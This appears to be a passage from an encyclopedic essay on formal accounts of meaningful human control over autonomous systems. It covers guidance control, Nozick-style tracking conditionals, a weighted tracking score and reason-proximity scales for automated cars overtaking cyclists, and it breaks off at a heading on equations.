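# Formal models of tracking and tracing: logical, causal and control-theoretic accounts of meaningful human control

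## The tracking and tracing conditions and where they come from

Meaningful human control is the kind of control over a machine that makes it fair to hold people responsible for what the machine does. The idea comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, and philosophers, lawyers and engineers now also apply it to self-driving cars, surgical robots and hiring software. One leading account sets two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the machine's behaviour to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation. Tracing requires at least one person involved in the machine's design or use to understand both what it can do and that they will have to answer for it. Both conditions are stated in ordinary prose, so an engineer cannot check a design against them directly. Logicians, computer scientists and control engineers have therefore tried to restate them as conditionals,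 equations, tests and causal models.

A person can be formally in charge of a machine and have very little control over it. A soldier whose entire job is to press a button whenever a light comes on is literally "in the loop", since nothing fires without the soldier, but has no information on which to refuse. The Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) use this example in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* to argue that being present is not enough for meaningful control. Contributing causally is not enough either, since someone may steer a system deliberately while misunderstanding what it can do or being unable to react properly. A government also cannot fix the problem by naming someone as the responsible officer. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention and opportunity, so blaming an officer who had none of these would be unfair, and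 a court might well refuse to convict. When nobody can properly answer for a harmful outcome, there is a responsibility gap.

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the weapons debate with *Killer Robots* (2013), in which the British campaign group Article 36 asked for such control over every individual attack. This meant adequate information for the people planning the attack, a positive human action to start it, and accountability for the result. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) reports that many states liked the phrase, partly because it left room for some autonomy in weapons and meant they didn't have to define "autonomy". But UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warned that people were using the phrase without saying whether humans should control the weapon system, its critical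 functions, or the single attack.

### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven drew on the philosophy of free will for a more exact notion of control. In a 1998 book, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that a person is responsible for an action only if they have "guidance control" over it. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, explains the notion with two car journeys. In the first, a driver turns right in a car that works normally, and could have turned left. In the second, the driver turns right in the same way, but the steering has a hidden fault, and any attempt to go left would also have sent the car to the right. The second driver could not have made the car go anywhere else, but still guided it to the right. A driver who made the car go right by sneezing would have caused the turn without guiding it. Fischer holds that responsibility requires this guidance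 but not the power to bring about a different outcome.

Guidance control requires that the decision mechanism producing an action respond to reasons and that it be the agent's own. The "mechanism" is just the way the action comes about, which for people is usually ordinary practical reasoning. To find out whether it responds to reasons, one holds the mechanism fixed, imagines different reasons, and asks whether the agent would act differently. Responding to reasons takes two abilities, recognising a reason and acting on it. An agoraphobe who sees someone in the street needing help, and who could give it without serious risk, may recognise that they ought to go out but find it extremely difficult because of the phobia. Their behaviour comes from their own mind, but it does not respond to the reason they recognise.

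Fischer's theory tests whether the mechanism that actually produced an action responds to reasons, rather than whether the whole person does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with Frank Zappa playing the banjo. A demon wants him to play, and would manipulate him into playing if he showed any sign of stopping. Zappa would therefore play whatever reasons he had to stop, so the person in his situation is not responsive to reasons at all. But the demon never intervenes, and the process that actually led Zappa to play would have responded if Jimi Hendrix had walked in and asked for the electric guitar.

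The ownership requirement addresses manipulation. Somebody could use hypnosis or secret brain stimulation to install an excellent reasons-responsive mechanism in another person, who would then respond to reasons without being responsible for the result. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. They see that their choices affect the world and that others may react to them morally because of those effects, and they hold both views on appropriate evidence. Someone who tosses a coin to settle an important matter has knowingly relied on a random procedure and cannot shift responsibility for the outcome to the coin.

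*The Truth about Tracing* (Fischer and Tognazzini, 2009) discusses a version of the drunk driver case. Dan gets drunk at a party, drives home, and runs over a pedestrian because his reflexes are impaired. At the moment of the accident he lacks the control that responsibility requires. He is still responsible, because his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink, when he had control and knew, or should have known, what drinking before driving can lead to. Tracing requires both knowledge and control at that earlier moment. If someone had slipped a drug into Dan's tea, there would be no such moment, and responsibility would trace back to whoever drugged the tea.

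### From one mind to people and machines together

Fischer and Ravizza's theory is about individual people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it by treating a machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, much as some philosophers of mind treat notebooks and tools as parts of a person's thinking. A weapon, its sensors and software, its operators and their interface then form one decision mechanism, and one can ask the same questions about it that Fischer and Ravizza ask about a mind.

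The tracking condition adapts reasons-responsiveness to decision-making systems. To be under meaningful human control, a system must be demonstrably and verifiably "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many models, devices and layers of software lie between a human being and the final effect. The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick, who defined knowledge by what a person would believe if the facts were different. The system must follow both the relevant facts and the reasons of the relevant people, and change its behaviour when there is a morally important difference in either. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury moves with the temperature but not when only the humidity changes.

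The reasons must be human, but they can come from designers, legislators and policy-makers as well as the operator. An automated car should follow the traffic rules set by the public authority and some of the unwritten conventions of the road, but possibly not its driver's idiosyncratic reading of them. Engineers can also satisfy the tracking condition by changing the road. For example, a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under control if it has a lane to itself. Tracking therefore depends on both the machine and its setting, so a test of the software alone could give a false positive or a false negative.

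Ownership becomes the tracing condition, and the drunk driver's single life becomes a chain of people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example is a pilot who flies with an automatic collision-avoidance system. The pilot ought to check beforehand, or have others check, whether the system will allow them to do what they ought to do in an emergency. If they skip the check and later find themselves locked in, their responsibility traces back to the omission. But no pilot can inspect everything, and if an engineer or a mechanic further back failed in their part, the responsibility may trace to them. The condition requires that the system's actions be traceable to a proper moral understanding in at least one person involved in its design or use, who

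- (a) understands, or is in a position to understand, the system's capabilities and the effects its use may have in the world; and
- (b) understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately react to them morally because of those effects and because of their own role.

The former war-crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon has listed what a commander would have to weigh before using an autonomous weapon, including whether the weapon could comply with the law in that particular battlespace, whether staff could switch it off at once, and whether an enemy could tamper with its software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven infer that a procedure ordering commanders to consider all this does not make them able to do so. They therefore disagree with the legal scholar Mark Roorda, who thinks NATO's existing targeting procedures can secure enough control. But they side with him against the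 critics who insist that a human must start each attack shortly before it happens, because control as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define it can operate at a distance in space and time.

### Two cases that test the conditions

Suppose that the programmers of a weapon know its limits well but do not feel answerable for its use, because they assume that the military will take the morally important decisions. The commanders accept that those decisions are theirs, but they overestimate the weapon because they lack training. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is a responsibility gap, even though everyone means well, because no single person both understands the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use. Requiring both of one person makes sense because they want tracing to prevent harm as well as to find a culprit afterwards, and in this organisation nobody who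 could foresee an accident feels responsible for preventing it.

The case also shows that clause (b) is loosely worded. Someone satisfies it by being "in a position to understand" that others will blame them, and the programmers could presumably have worked that out. If so, they meet both clauses and there is no gap. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven find a gap because, in discussing the case, they require actual awareness of being answerable. But that reading is open to an old objection to Fischer and Ravizza, which the supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* attributes to Andrew Eshleman. The objection is that failing to see oneself as the source of a harm is often exactly what one is guilty of. By the same reasoning, indifference should not excuse programmers.

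In the opposite case, a commander knows that an autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of armed conflict but uses it anyway to gain a military advantage, and succeeds. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that both conditions are met. The commander understands the weapon and knows they are answerable for using it, and the weapon responds to the commander's reasons and to the battlefield features the commander intends. The attack is a deliberate crime, and the commander is clearly to blame. Meaningful human control is therefore necessary but far from sufficient for a machine to be morally acceptable.

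Even if that conclusion is right, it is unclear which reasons count as "relevant". If the reasons relevant in the circumstances include the protection of civilians, this weapon does not track them. It satisfies the tracking condition only if the relevant reasons are whatever reasons the commander happens to have. Philosophers dispute whether a machine should follow normative reasons (what counts in favour of an action) or motivating ones (what in fact moves someone to act).

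### What a formal version has to supply

A formal version has to define "relevant" with a list of the people whose reasons count, a list of those reasons, and a rule for resolving conflicts between them, such as when a passenger is in a hurry but the speed limit is low. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave all this to the context and admit that filling it in is a moral choice. Whoever writes the formula still has to make that choice, and has to make it openly.

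It also needs a set of alternative situations and a decision about what stays the same across them. Fischer relies on intuition to say when two actions come from the same mechanism, and critics complain that he has no principled way of telling. An engineer has to decide whether the mechanism is the trained network, the network plus an emergency brake that never fired, or both of these plus the person supervising them. A car might pass under one answer and fail under another, for much the same reason that Zappa does with and without his demon.

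Requiring the mechanism to respond to every good reason would set the standard too high, because nobody who knowingly did wrong would meet it. Fischer and Ravizza choose an intermediate standard, which Todd and Tognazzini (2008) set out clause by clause in *A Problem for Guidance Control*. The agent must recognise reasons in an understandable pattern across possible situations. Someone who sees that $5 million is too much for a concert ticket, but not that $6 million is, fails this condition. The agent needs to act on a reason in only one possible situation, on the theory that anyone who can act on one reason can act on any. Many philosophers doubt that this is true of people, and it would be reckless to assume it of a car.

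Todd and Tognazzini's own objection applies even more directly to machines. In their example, Tony recognises everyone's pain except yours as a reason not to slap them. His pattern of recognition is nearly perfect, so he seems to qualify as responsible for slapping you, although he could not have recognised the one reason against it. Suppose a car detects every kind of pedestrian except people in wheelchairs. It would score well on average across many situations but still fail to detect a person in a wheelchair. One repair they consider is to require that the agent can recognise the reason actually present. Anyone formalising the condition has to decide whether it measures a general tendency, the case at hand, or both.

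The tracing condition does not specify whose knowledge counts, at what time, or how detailed it must be. Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, argues that many apparent cases of tracing fail because nobody could have foreseen the outcome at the earlier time. In one of his examples, Jeff turns himself into a jerk at fifteen to impress girls, and decades later lays off employees in a despicable way, which he could not have foreseen at fifteen. Fischer and Tognazzini reply that he could have foreseen treating some people badly at some point, and that this is enough. Shabo (2014), in *More Trouble with Tracing*, answers that describing the outcome more broadly does not resolve the larger problem. Designers are often in Jeff's position. A carmaker may know for years that its software sometimes misjudges cyclists, without foreseeing that one of its cars will kill a particular cyclist on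 a particular road after an update that another team wrote. Whether the death traces back to the carmaker depends on whether it had to foresee that specific accident or only accidents of that kind, and on whether the relevant time is the design, the sale or the update.

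## Tracking as a set of counterfactual conditionals

The tracking condition concerns what a machine would do if the facts or people's reasons were different. The most direct way to formalise it is therefore as counterfactuals, statements of the form "if A were true, C would be true". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do this with two conditionals that Robert Nozick devised to define knowledge.

### Nozick's conditionals

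A belief can be true and well supported without being knowledge. Someone is watching Federer play Nadal in a Wimbledon final, goes to make coffee, comes back to find Federer serving for the match, and switches off, convinced that Federer has won. In fact rain has stopped play and the BBC is showing last year's final between the same two players, which Federer also won. Play later resumes and Federer does win. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tell this story to explain why Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, adds two conditions to true belief. A person S knows that P only if

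- S would not believe P if P were false (philosophers now call this sensitivity);
- S would believe P if P were true (adherence).

The viewer's belief is not sensitive, because they would have seen that old match point even if Federer had lost. Nozick uses a case of Gilbert Harman's to show why adherence is needed even when P is true and S believes it. Someone kills a dictator, the newspapers report it in their first edition, and then all the country's media falsely deny it. One person happens to miss the denials and goes on believing the truth. They would have believed the denials like everybody else had they seen them, so their true belief is a fluke. When sensitivity and adherence both hold, Nozick says the belief "tracks" the truth.

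### When a counterfactual is true

In elementary logic, an "if-then" sentence is true whenever its first half is false. Under this rule every counterfactual would be true, including "if I had heated this butter to 150°, it would have stayed solid". Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis instead evaluate counterfactuals using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. They order these worlds by similarity to the actual world. "If A were true, C would be true", written A □→ C, is true when C holds in the nearest worlds where A holds. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" can therefore be true even if the match fails to light in more distant worlds where the room has no oxygen.

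Stalnaker assumes that there is always exactly one nearest world, whereas Lewis allows ties. Corrêa and de Oliveira (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis by Algorithmic Complexity*, illustrate the difference with a fair coin that nobody tossed. For Stalnaker, either "it would have landed heads" or "it would have landed tails" must be true. For Lewis, both are false, because neither kind of world is nearer than the other. Lewis also allows worlds to get closer and closer without end, so his rule is that A □→ C is true if some world with both A and C is closer than every world with A but not C. An engineer with a finite list of test situations can ignore that complication, because a model with finitely many worlds always has nearest ones (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Counterfactuals*). But ties still matter to the engineer. If a car would brake in one of two situations tied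 for nearest and not in the other, Lewis's rule makes it false that the car would brake, and a safety engineer should want that result.

Neither philosopher offers a measure of similarity. Lewis gives a rough ranking, in which avoiding large violations of natural law matters most, followed by matching particular facts over as much of space and time as possible. Critics such as Michael Morreau object that nobody knows how to add up similarities and differences. *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares worlds without adding anything up. It describes each world by a list of facts and a list of causal rules. One world is at least as close to the actual world as another if it keeps every actual rule and every actual fact that the other keeps.

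Their example is a video game in which key 3 makes a character jump. Nobody is pressing a key and the character is standing still. There are two ways to imagine the player pressing key 3. Either the character jumps, which changes an extra fact, or the key fails to work, which breaks a rule. Neither world is closer to the actual one than the other, so the character only *might* jump. It *would* jump if one stipulates that the rule stays in force. Anyone making a claim about what a machine would do likewise has to stipulate that the machine works as it actually does. Checking such claims automatically can be very slow. Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.

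On Lewis's theory, adherence would hold automatically for every true belief, because no world is closer to the actual world than the actual world itself. Nozick therefore departs from Lewis and requires S to believe P wherever P is true within some distance of the actual world. A single correct response does not establish adherence, so a tester has to vary the light, the angle or the speed while keeping P true.

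### Tracking facts and tracking reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the conditionals to a person who relies on a machine. Let P be "there are children at the target", and let M be the system a soldier uses to find out. M tracks P if

- M would not report children if there were none and the soldier used M to check;
- M would report children if there were some and the soldier used M to check.

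The clause about using M also comes from Nozick. He added it to handle the case of a grandmother who sees that her grandson is well. If he were ill, the family would keep him away and tell her he was fine, so she would still believe he was well. But her belief would then come from what they told her, not from looking at him, which is the method she actually used.

Tracking the facts is half of what they call a dual relation. The system must also track the moral reasons of the relevant people and act on them. If R is such a reason and b is the behaviour it calls for, then R □→ b and not-R □→ not-b must both be true of the system. If the people at the target turn out to be young men carrying explosives rather than children, the commander might lawfully attack them. If that changes the commander's reasons, the system's behaviour should change too. Either relation can fail while the other holds.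 A drone might correctly report children and fire anyway because nobody connected the report to the firing decision. Another might have a reliable rule against firing near children but break it because it misclassifies them as adults.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the condition, on which a system tracks a reason if and only if a change in the reason would change what the system does. This is slightly too weak, because a car that responded to a passenger's medical emergency by pulling over and locking its doors would meet the condition without doing what the emergency requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's own wording is that the system would change its behaviour "accordingly".

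Whether a system tracks a reason also depends on when the reason changes. In *Where Tracking Loses Traction*, Barrington raises a similar problem for Nozick, using the example of someone who sees lightning and expects thunder. The belief is sensitive if there would have been no lightning had no thunder been coming, but not if there would have been lightning without thunder. A weapon with no radio link after launch seems to track its commander's reasons, because the commander would have programmed it differently if they had had different reasons all along. But if the commander changes their mind a minute after launch, the weapon's behavior stays the same. A formal version therefore has to state when the reason changes. For a weapon that flies for hours, a change after launch is the harder and more relevant test.

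### Huskies and wolves

A program can give the right answers while tracking the wrong thing. In an example that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, a program learns to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It sorts new photographs correctly, but it does so by detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training photographs stand in snow and the huskies do not.

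A program labels a photograph of a wolf in snow "wolf". Replacing the snow with green vegetation while keeping the wolf tests adherence. The program now labels the photograph "husky", so adherence fails.

Checking sensitivity means replacing the wolf with a husky, and the result depends on which photograph counts as nearest. If the background stays the same, the program labels a husky in snow "wolf", so sensitivity fails. On a second reading, the nearest photograph is the one that would have been there if it had not been one of a wolf. This would probably be an ordinary husky photograph without snow, which the program labels correctly. A tester who draws new photographs from the same collection is in effect using this second reading and will find nothing wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven rule it out by requiring correct labels "in a great variety of possible worlds", with snow and with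 vegetation. This requirement is stronger than Nozick's sensitivity, which concerns only the nearest worlds where P is false.

### Recognising a reason and acting on it

The conditionals for reasons do not distinguish between two abilities that Fischer and Ravizza separate, receptivity (the ability to recognise reasons) and reactivity (the ability to act on them). Their "moderate" responsiveness, the intermediate standard from the previous section, combines regular receptivity (an understandable pattern of recognising reasons) with weak reactivity (acting on a sufficient reason in at least one possible situation).

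A regular pattern of responses has to make sense to a third party who knows the agent's values and beliefs, so several bizarre responses do not make one. Michael McKenna discusses Edwina, who would refuse to help a man called Edward only if he were wearing a Yankees hat, had just been singing a Beatles song, or smelled of garlic. Adding more reasons of this sort would not make her pattern any more sensible.

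Coates and Swenson (2012) illustrate how little weak reactivity requires in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*. Marcia is depressed and doesn't get off the couch to collect a friend from the airport as she promised, though she knows she ought to go. She is still weakly reactive, because she would have left the apartment for a million dollars or if it had been on fire. Thomas breaks the same promise to watch a film he has seen many times, and a small change in the television schedule would have got him to the airport. Coates and Swenson conclude that Thomas is more to blame, because the nearest world in which he acts on a sufficient reason is closer to the actual one than Marcia's is.

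Critics think that one possible reaction is too few even for people. Coates and Swenson report that McKenna requires more than one, though fewer than regular receptivity would involve. *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) uses psychopathy to argue that reactivity involves at least two abilities.

Reacting to a reason in one possible case is certainly not enough for a machine. Suppose a car's perception software detects every pedestrian in all weathers, but a fault in its planning software makes it brake only for those walking dogs. The car regularly recognises the relevant reasons and reacts to at least one, so it is moderately responsive, but it still hits pedestrians without dogs. That Marcia would run from a fire is some evidence that she could have gone to the airport, but the car's braking for dog-walkers is no evidence that it can brake for anyone else, because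 one branch of a program can work while the others fail.

Fischer and Ravizza set a low bar for reactivity so that wrongdoers remain open to blame. This reason also doesn't apply to the machine, since nobody is proposing to blame the car. The machine's part of the joint decision mechanism should therefore have regular reactivity as well as regular receptivity, while the human standard can still apply to the people in it. "Regular" cannot mean "without exception", since most machine-learning systems make some errors. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this and say that each purpose may need its own reasonable threshold. A care robot, for instance, should respond more reliably to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. But they do not specify which quantity the threshold would apply to.

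### Turning tracking into a score

Leitgeb, in *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals. Part A*, lets a counterfactual be true despite exceptions, as long as the exceptions are not too widespread. One can go a step further and measure how widespread they are. Fix a system M. Choose situations s₁ to sₙ, each of which differs from the actual one in a way that gives some relevant person a reason for M to behave differently. Give each situation a weight wᵢ, so that the weights add up to 1. Let cᵢ be 1 if M's behaviour changes as the reason requires, and 0 if it does not. The tracking score is then

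T = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ.

For the wolf program, let cᵢ be 1 when the label is right. The same program scores 0.95 if 95% of the weight goes to photographs with the usual background (wolves in snow, huskies without it), and 0.5, the same as tossing a coin, if the four combinations of animal and background get equal weight.

The previous section's example of a car that fails to detect people in wheelchairs shows how much room there is for choice. The car actually drives over an empty crossing, while in each altered situation somebody is on the crossing and the car ought to stop. The weights are invented for this example.

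| Who is on the crossing | Does the car stop? | Equal weights | Weights by frequency | Weights by vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, by day | Yes | 0.20 | 0.600 | 0.10 |
| Adult, at night | Yes | 0.20 | 0.250 | 0.15 |
| Child | Yes | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.25 |
| Cyclist | Yes | 0.20 | 0.045 | 0.20 |
| Person in a wheelchair | No | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.30 |
| **Tracking score** | | **0.80** | **0.995** | **0.70** |

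A manufacturer could report 99.5% and a disability organisation 70%, and both would have calculated correctly. The list of situations is just as easy to adjust. If the tester splits "adult, by day" into ten situations with differently coloured coats, the list grows to fourteen, the car passes thirteen, and the equally weighted score rises from 0.80 to 0.93. Random testing does not solve the problem either, because a tester who draws 200 situations in proportion to their frequency has a 37% chance of never drawing a wheelchair user.

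Choosing the weights means deciding how much each group's safety counts. It is sensible at least to publish the results for each group separately, so that a score of 0 for wheelchair users is visible however small their weight. The question of which situations to include also arises for CARE-Drive, a procedure for testing driving models, and for solvers that check decision code against every situation in a formal description.

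The score also fails to penalise responses to irrelevant changes. A car that drove over the empty crossing but stopped whenever anything about the scene was different, even the colour of a parked car, would score 1 in all three columns. Detecting this flaw requires a second list of situations, in which something changes but no relevant reason does, and a count of how often the behaviour stays the same.

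Coates and Swenson measure degree by the distance to the nearest world in which the agent reacts. This is less useful here because the car reacts to an adult in daylight, a very near and ordinary situation, so it would count as highly reactive. For a machine, the distance to the nearest *failure* is more informative.

### Kripke's barns

The best known of the many counterexamples to Nozick come from Saul Kripke. In one, as Alspector-Kelly recounts it in *Epistemic Closure*, the countryside is full of convincing fake barns, but only real barns are red. A visitor who knows none of this sees a red barn. Their belief that it is a red barn is sensitive, because if no red barn were there, they would have seen nothing that looked like one. Their belief that it is a barn is not sensitive, because if it were not a barn, it would be a fake of another colour, and they would still take it for a barn.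 On Nozick's theory, the visitor might therefore know that it is a red barn without knowing that it is a barn.

This is a failure of closure, the principle that people who know something also know what they correctly deduce from it. Nozick accepted such failures. He held that he knew he was sitting in Jerusalem but did not know that he wasn't floating in a tank on Alpha Centauri while someone stimulated his brain, because in the tank he would still have believed that he wasn't in one. Many philosophers think that a theory with this consequence must be wrong.

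The consequence is much easier to accept for control, where it describes an ordinary defect and does not require giving up a principle. A car might label cyclists correctly but label blowing plastic bags "unknown road user". If there were no cyclist, it would not report one. If there were no road user, there might still be a bag, which it would report as a road user. So the car tracks "there is a cyclist ahead" but not "there is a road user ahead", although the first implies the second. This affects how engineers can argue for a system's safety. They cannot infer from tests with cyclists that the car tracks road users, so they have to test at the level of generality at which the reason applies.

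Nozick's defenders often reply by requiring the evidence, rather than the belief, to be sensitive. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* defends a version of this that preserves closure. A boy at London Zoo sees a zebra and knows it is one, because it would not look like that if it were not a zebra. At a Crimean zoo that also keeps a convincing zebra-donkey cross, the same boy with the same eyesight sees another zebra but doesn't know it is one, because it might have been the cross. Similarly, a car that mistakes life-size pictures of people for people may track pedestrians in one town but not in another where buses carry such pictures, so test results from one town do not automatically hold in the next.

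Other epistemologists have replaced sensitivity with safety, which requires that P would be true if S believed it. Safety is the contrapositive of sensitivity, but a system can come close to meeting one condition while falling well short of the other. Suppose a pedestrian is present 1% of the times a car checks the road, and the car misses one pedestrian in twenty and never gives a false alarm. When it reports a clear road, the road is clear 99.95% of the time, which is close to safe. But the car would still have a 5% chance of missing a pedestrian who stepped out. Safety matters to someone deciding whether to believe the report. Control depends on whether the machine responds to people, which is a matter of sensitivity, whatever problems sensitivity has as a theory of knowledge.

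### Proxies and luck

Behaviour can also vary with a reason by coincidence. Suppose a delivery robot slows down outside schools, as the city wants, but does so because the streets there happen to be uneven. When the city resurfaces the streets, the robot speeds up. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a British naval defence system in the Falklands War that classified an incoming Exocet missile fired by Argentina as friendly because Exocets were French. The system was tracking whether the missile was of a kind that allies usually had, which is a good proxy for "friendly" only when enemies don't have the same kind.

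A proxy can be harmless. A thermometer indicates temperature through the height of its mercury, which is acceptable because a law of nature links the two. A proxy is harmful when, in situations that matter, it can occur without the reason or the reason can occur without it. The remedy is to test those situations deliberately, by sending the robot down a smooth street with a school and an uneven street without one. This works only for proxies that somebody has thought of. Nozick's conditionals describe how two things vary together but not why, so an unsuspected proxy can go undetected if none of the tests separates it from the reason.

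In Barrington's purer case of luck, a patient chooses a medical test that overwhelming evidence has discredited. By an extraordinary series of coincidences, the evidence is misleading and the test is very accurate. The patient's belief in the result tracks the truth, but Barrington denies that it is knowledge. He acknowledges that Nozick's sympathisers can reply that knowledge does not require evidence of reliability. That reply does not work for meaningful human control, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive. If a hospital used a diagnostic program against all the evidence and was lucky, the program would track the relevant facts, but the hospital would have no justification for relying on it.

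### The same mechanism after an update

Each of these conditionals holds the mechanism fixed, so applying them requires a criterion for what counts as the same mechanism. Barrington shows how hard it is to give one for people. Suppose the grandmother's method is "looking at her grandson", and that if he were ill he would be sitting with a book. She would then look at him and still think he was well, so her belief is not sensitive, even though she actually sees him running around. If her method is instead "watching him run around", he must run around in the alternative world even if he is ill there. She would have the same evidence in both cases, so no belief could be sensitive.

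The mechanism is easier to identify in a machine, because an engineer can specify its exact configuration (the code, the trained network, the sensors and the role of the human operator) and let the inputs vary freely. But any retraining then produces a new mechanism, and the old test results describe a system that is no longer on the road. Defining the mechanism more broadly, as "the company's driving software", avoids this problem, but different versions may do opposite things in the same situation, so there is no single answer to what the software would do. Counting two versions as the same mechanism if they respond in the same way does not help either, because engineers would already have to have tested the new version to know that it does.

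The practical answer is to identify mechanisms by configuration and repeat the tests after every change. The results must be compared situation by situation, because a total score can hide changes. If an update teaches the car in the table to stop for wheelchairs but makes it miss children, its equally weighted score stays at 0.80, and a regulator who saw only that number would conclude that nothing had changed. If a system keeps learning while in use, the operator must either freeze it between tests or treat the learning procedure as the mechanism. In the second case, the list of situations must cover what the system might learn as well as what it might encounter.

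Safety backups raise the question of where the mechanism ends. Nozick had to exclude the grandmother's family from her method, because their lie would have produced the same belief if the boy were ill. An emergency brake that stops the car when its main software misses a cyclist is also a backup, but a desirable one. The brake counts as part of the mechanism when assessing whether the car responds to cyclists, provided that it is present and working in every car to which the result applies. Engineers should still test the main software without the brake to find out how often the car depends on it.

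## A control equation for an automated car overtaking a cyclist

Nozick's conditionals can test whether a car responds to a single reason, but in traffic several people's reasons usually bear on the same movement. When a car comes up behind a cyclist, the person in the car wants to get home, the cyclist wants enough room, and the law may prescribe how much. Philosophers and traffic engineers in Delft have tried to order such reasons and then build two of them into an equation that a car can use to decide when to overtake.

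### Near and distant reasons

In 1985 the traffic psychologist John Michon divided driving into three levels. Strategic planning concerns the destination and route, tactical manoeuvring covers actions such as overtaking or changing lanes, and operational control consists of steering, braking and accelerating. Decisions at a higher level constrain those below. For example, drivers who plan to leave the motorway at the next exit have to change lanes, which requires turning the wheel.

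Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, derive a notion of control from these levels. In this sense, a car is under someone's control to the extent that it responds to their plans, manoeuvres or operations. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think this condition is too easy to satisfy. A passenger who only types in a destination would be in control of a car whose workings they don't understand. The driving software would also be in control whenever it steers, although nobody can hold software responsible for an accident.

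They therefore extend Michon's levels upwards, using the philosophy of action. Michael Bratman distinguished what a person intends to do right now from their longer-term plans, and Joseph Raz argued that norms are also reasons for action, because they structure people's choices much as plans do. Donald Davidson pointed out that the same action can be explained by a narrow reason or by increasingly broad ones. A driver steers right to take the exit, but also to get home, and to be in bed early so as to work well the next day. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arrange all these reasons on a scale of proximity, by how closely they bear on what the system does.

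| Position on the scale | Who typically has such reasons | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest | Driver | Steer left now |
| Near | Driver | Overtake this cyclist |
| Middle | Driver or passenger | Get home by six |
| Distant | Designers and lawmakers | Leave cyclists a minimum distance |
| Most distant | Society | Do not endanger other people |

Proximity combines time and complexity. The nearest reasons are simple, and distant ones affect the car only through nearer ones. Proximity depends only on the order of the reasons, not on the length of the delay. A rover on Mars may respond to a steering command from Earth about 14 minutes late, but the command is still the nearest reason for the rover's movement. People can also have distant reasons without near ones, as when train passengers want to reach a city but have no view on how fast the train should take the bends.

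Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sketch a simple policy based on the scale. The car responds to a near reason only if it does not conflict with a more distant one, and it follows the nearest reason that passes this test. In one of their stories, Lucy distrusts her autopilot and drives home by hand through fog. The car lets her until she is about to hit a wreck, then swerves because driving straight conflicts with her plan to get home safely. John reaches the same wreck and would rather not stop. His car disables the wheel and pedals, pulls over, and tells him to get out and help, because the legal duty to rescue people is more distant than his plan to go home.

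They offer this only as an example and accept that another policy might put the driver's freedom first. A more basic problem is that a more distant reason is not always more important. The ban on crossing a solid white line is more distant than a driver's sudden intention to swerve around a child, but the car should cross the line. One could reply that the norm against killing people is more distant still, but this resolves the case only because the more important norm also happens to be more distant. The scale is useful for listing reasons and the people who have them, but it cannot determine which reason should take priority.

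### A car that obeys the pedals and misses the plan

The scale helps explain what was wrong with a dual-mode car, which either a person or software can drive. In 2016 a Tesla Model S on "Autopilot" failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road and drove into it, killing the Tesla's driver. The system required the driver to watch the road constantly and be ready to take over. Tesla argued that the car had performed within its known limits and that the driver had not been monitoring it properly, despite several warnings.

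If only the nearest reasons matter, the car did nothing wrong. It braked when the driver pressed the brake and switched modes when the driver switched them, and it would have stopped if the driver had braked in time. But the driver also had a more distant reason, to arrive safely, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio find that the car twice failed to respond to it. The car did not detect the lorry, and before that it had not detected that the driver was in no position to intervene either, so it did not slow down gradually and stop in the emergency lane.

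They conclude that more human intervention does not always increase meaningful human control. A car with more automation, able to notice an inattentive driver and stop, would have tracked that driver's reasons better. This seems right about tracking, but it doesn't settle whether tracing would also improve, since the driver might have understood the more capable car even less.

### The ordinary control loop

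Engineers usually think of control as a loop. A controller compares a target with feedback from a sensor and acts on the "plant" (the thing it controls) to reduce the difference. If cruise control has a target of 12 metres per second and the car is doing 11, the controller opens the throttle until the difference disappears. Engineers call this tracking as well, and they can measure how quickly the speed reaches the target, how far it overshoots and whether it settles.

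The control loop follows whatever target it is given. A cruise control that holds exactly 12 m/s while passing a wobbling cyclist is an excellent controller, but it does not respond to the cyclist. In *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022) distinguish the causal relation studied in classical control theory, in which a controller acts on a system, from tracking in the philosophical sense, a more abstract coordination in which behaviour matches reasons. They call meaningful human control a control philosophy rather than an operational control theory. To use it in a car's controller, an engineer must first express the reasons as numbers.

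### The equations

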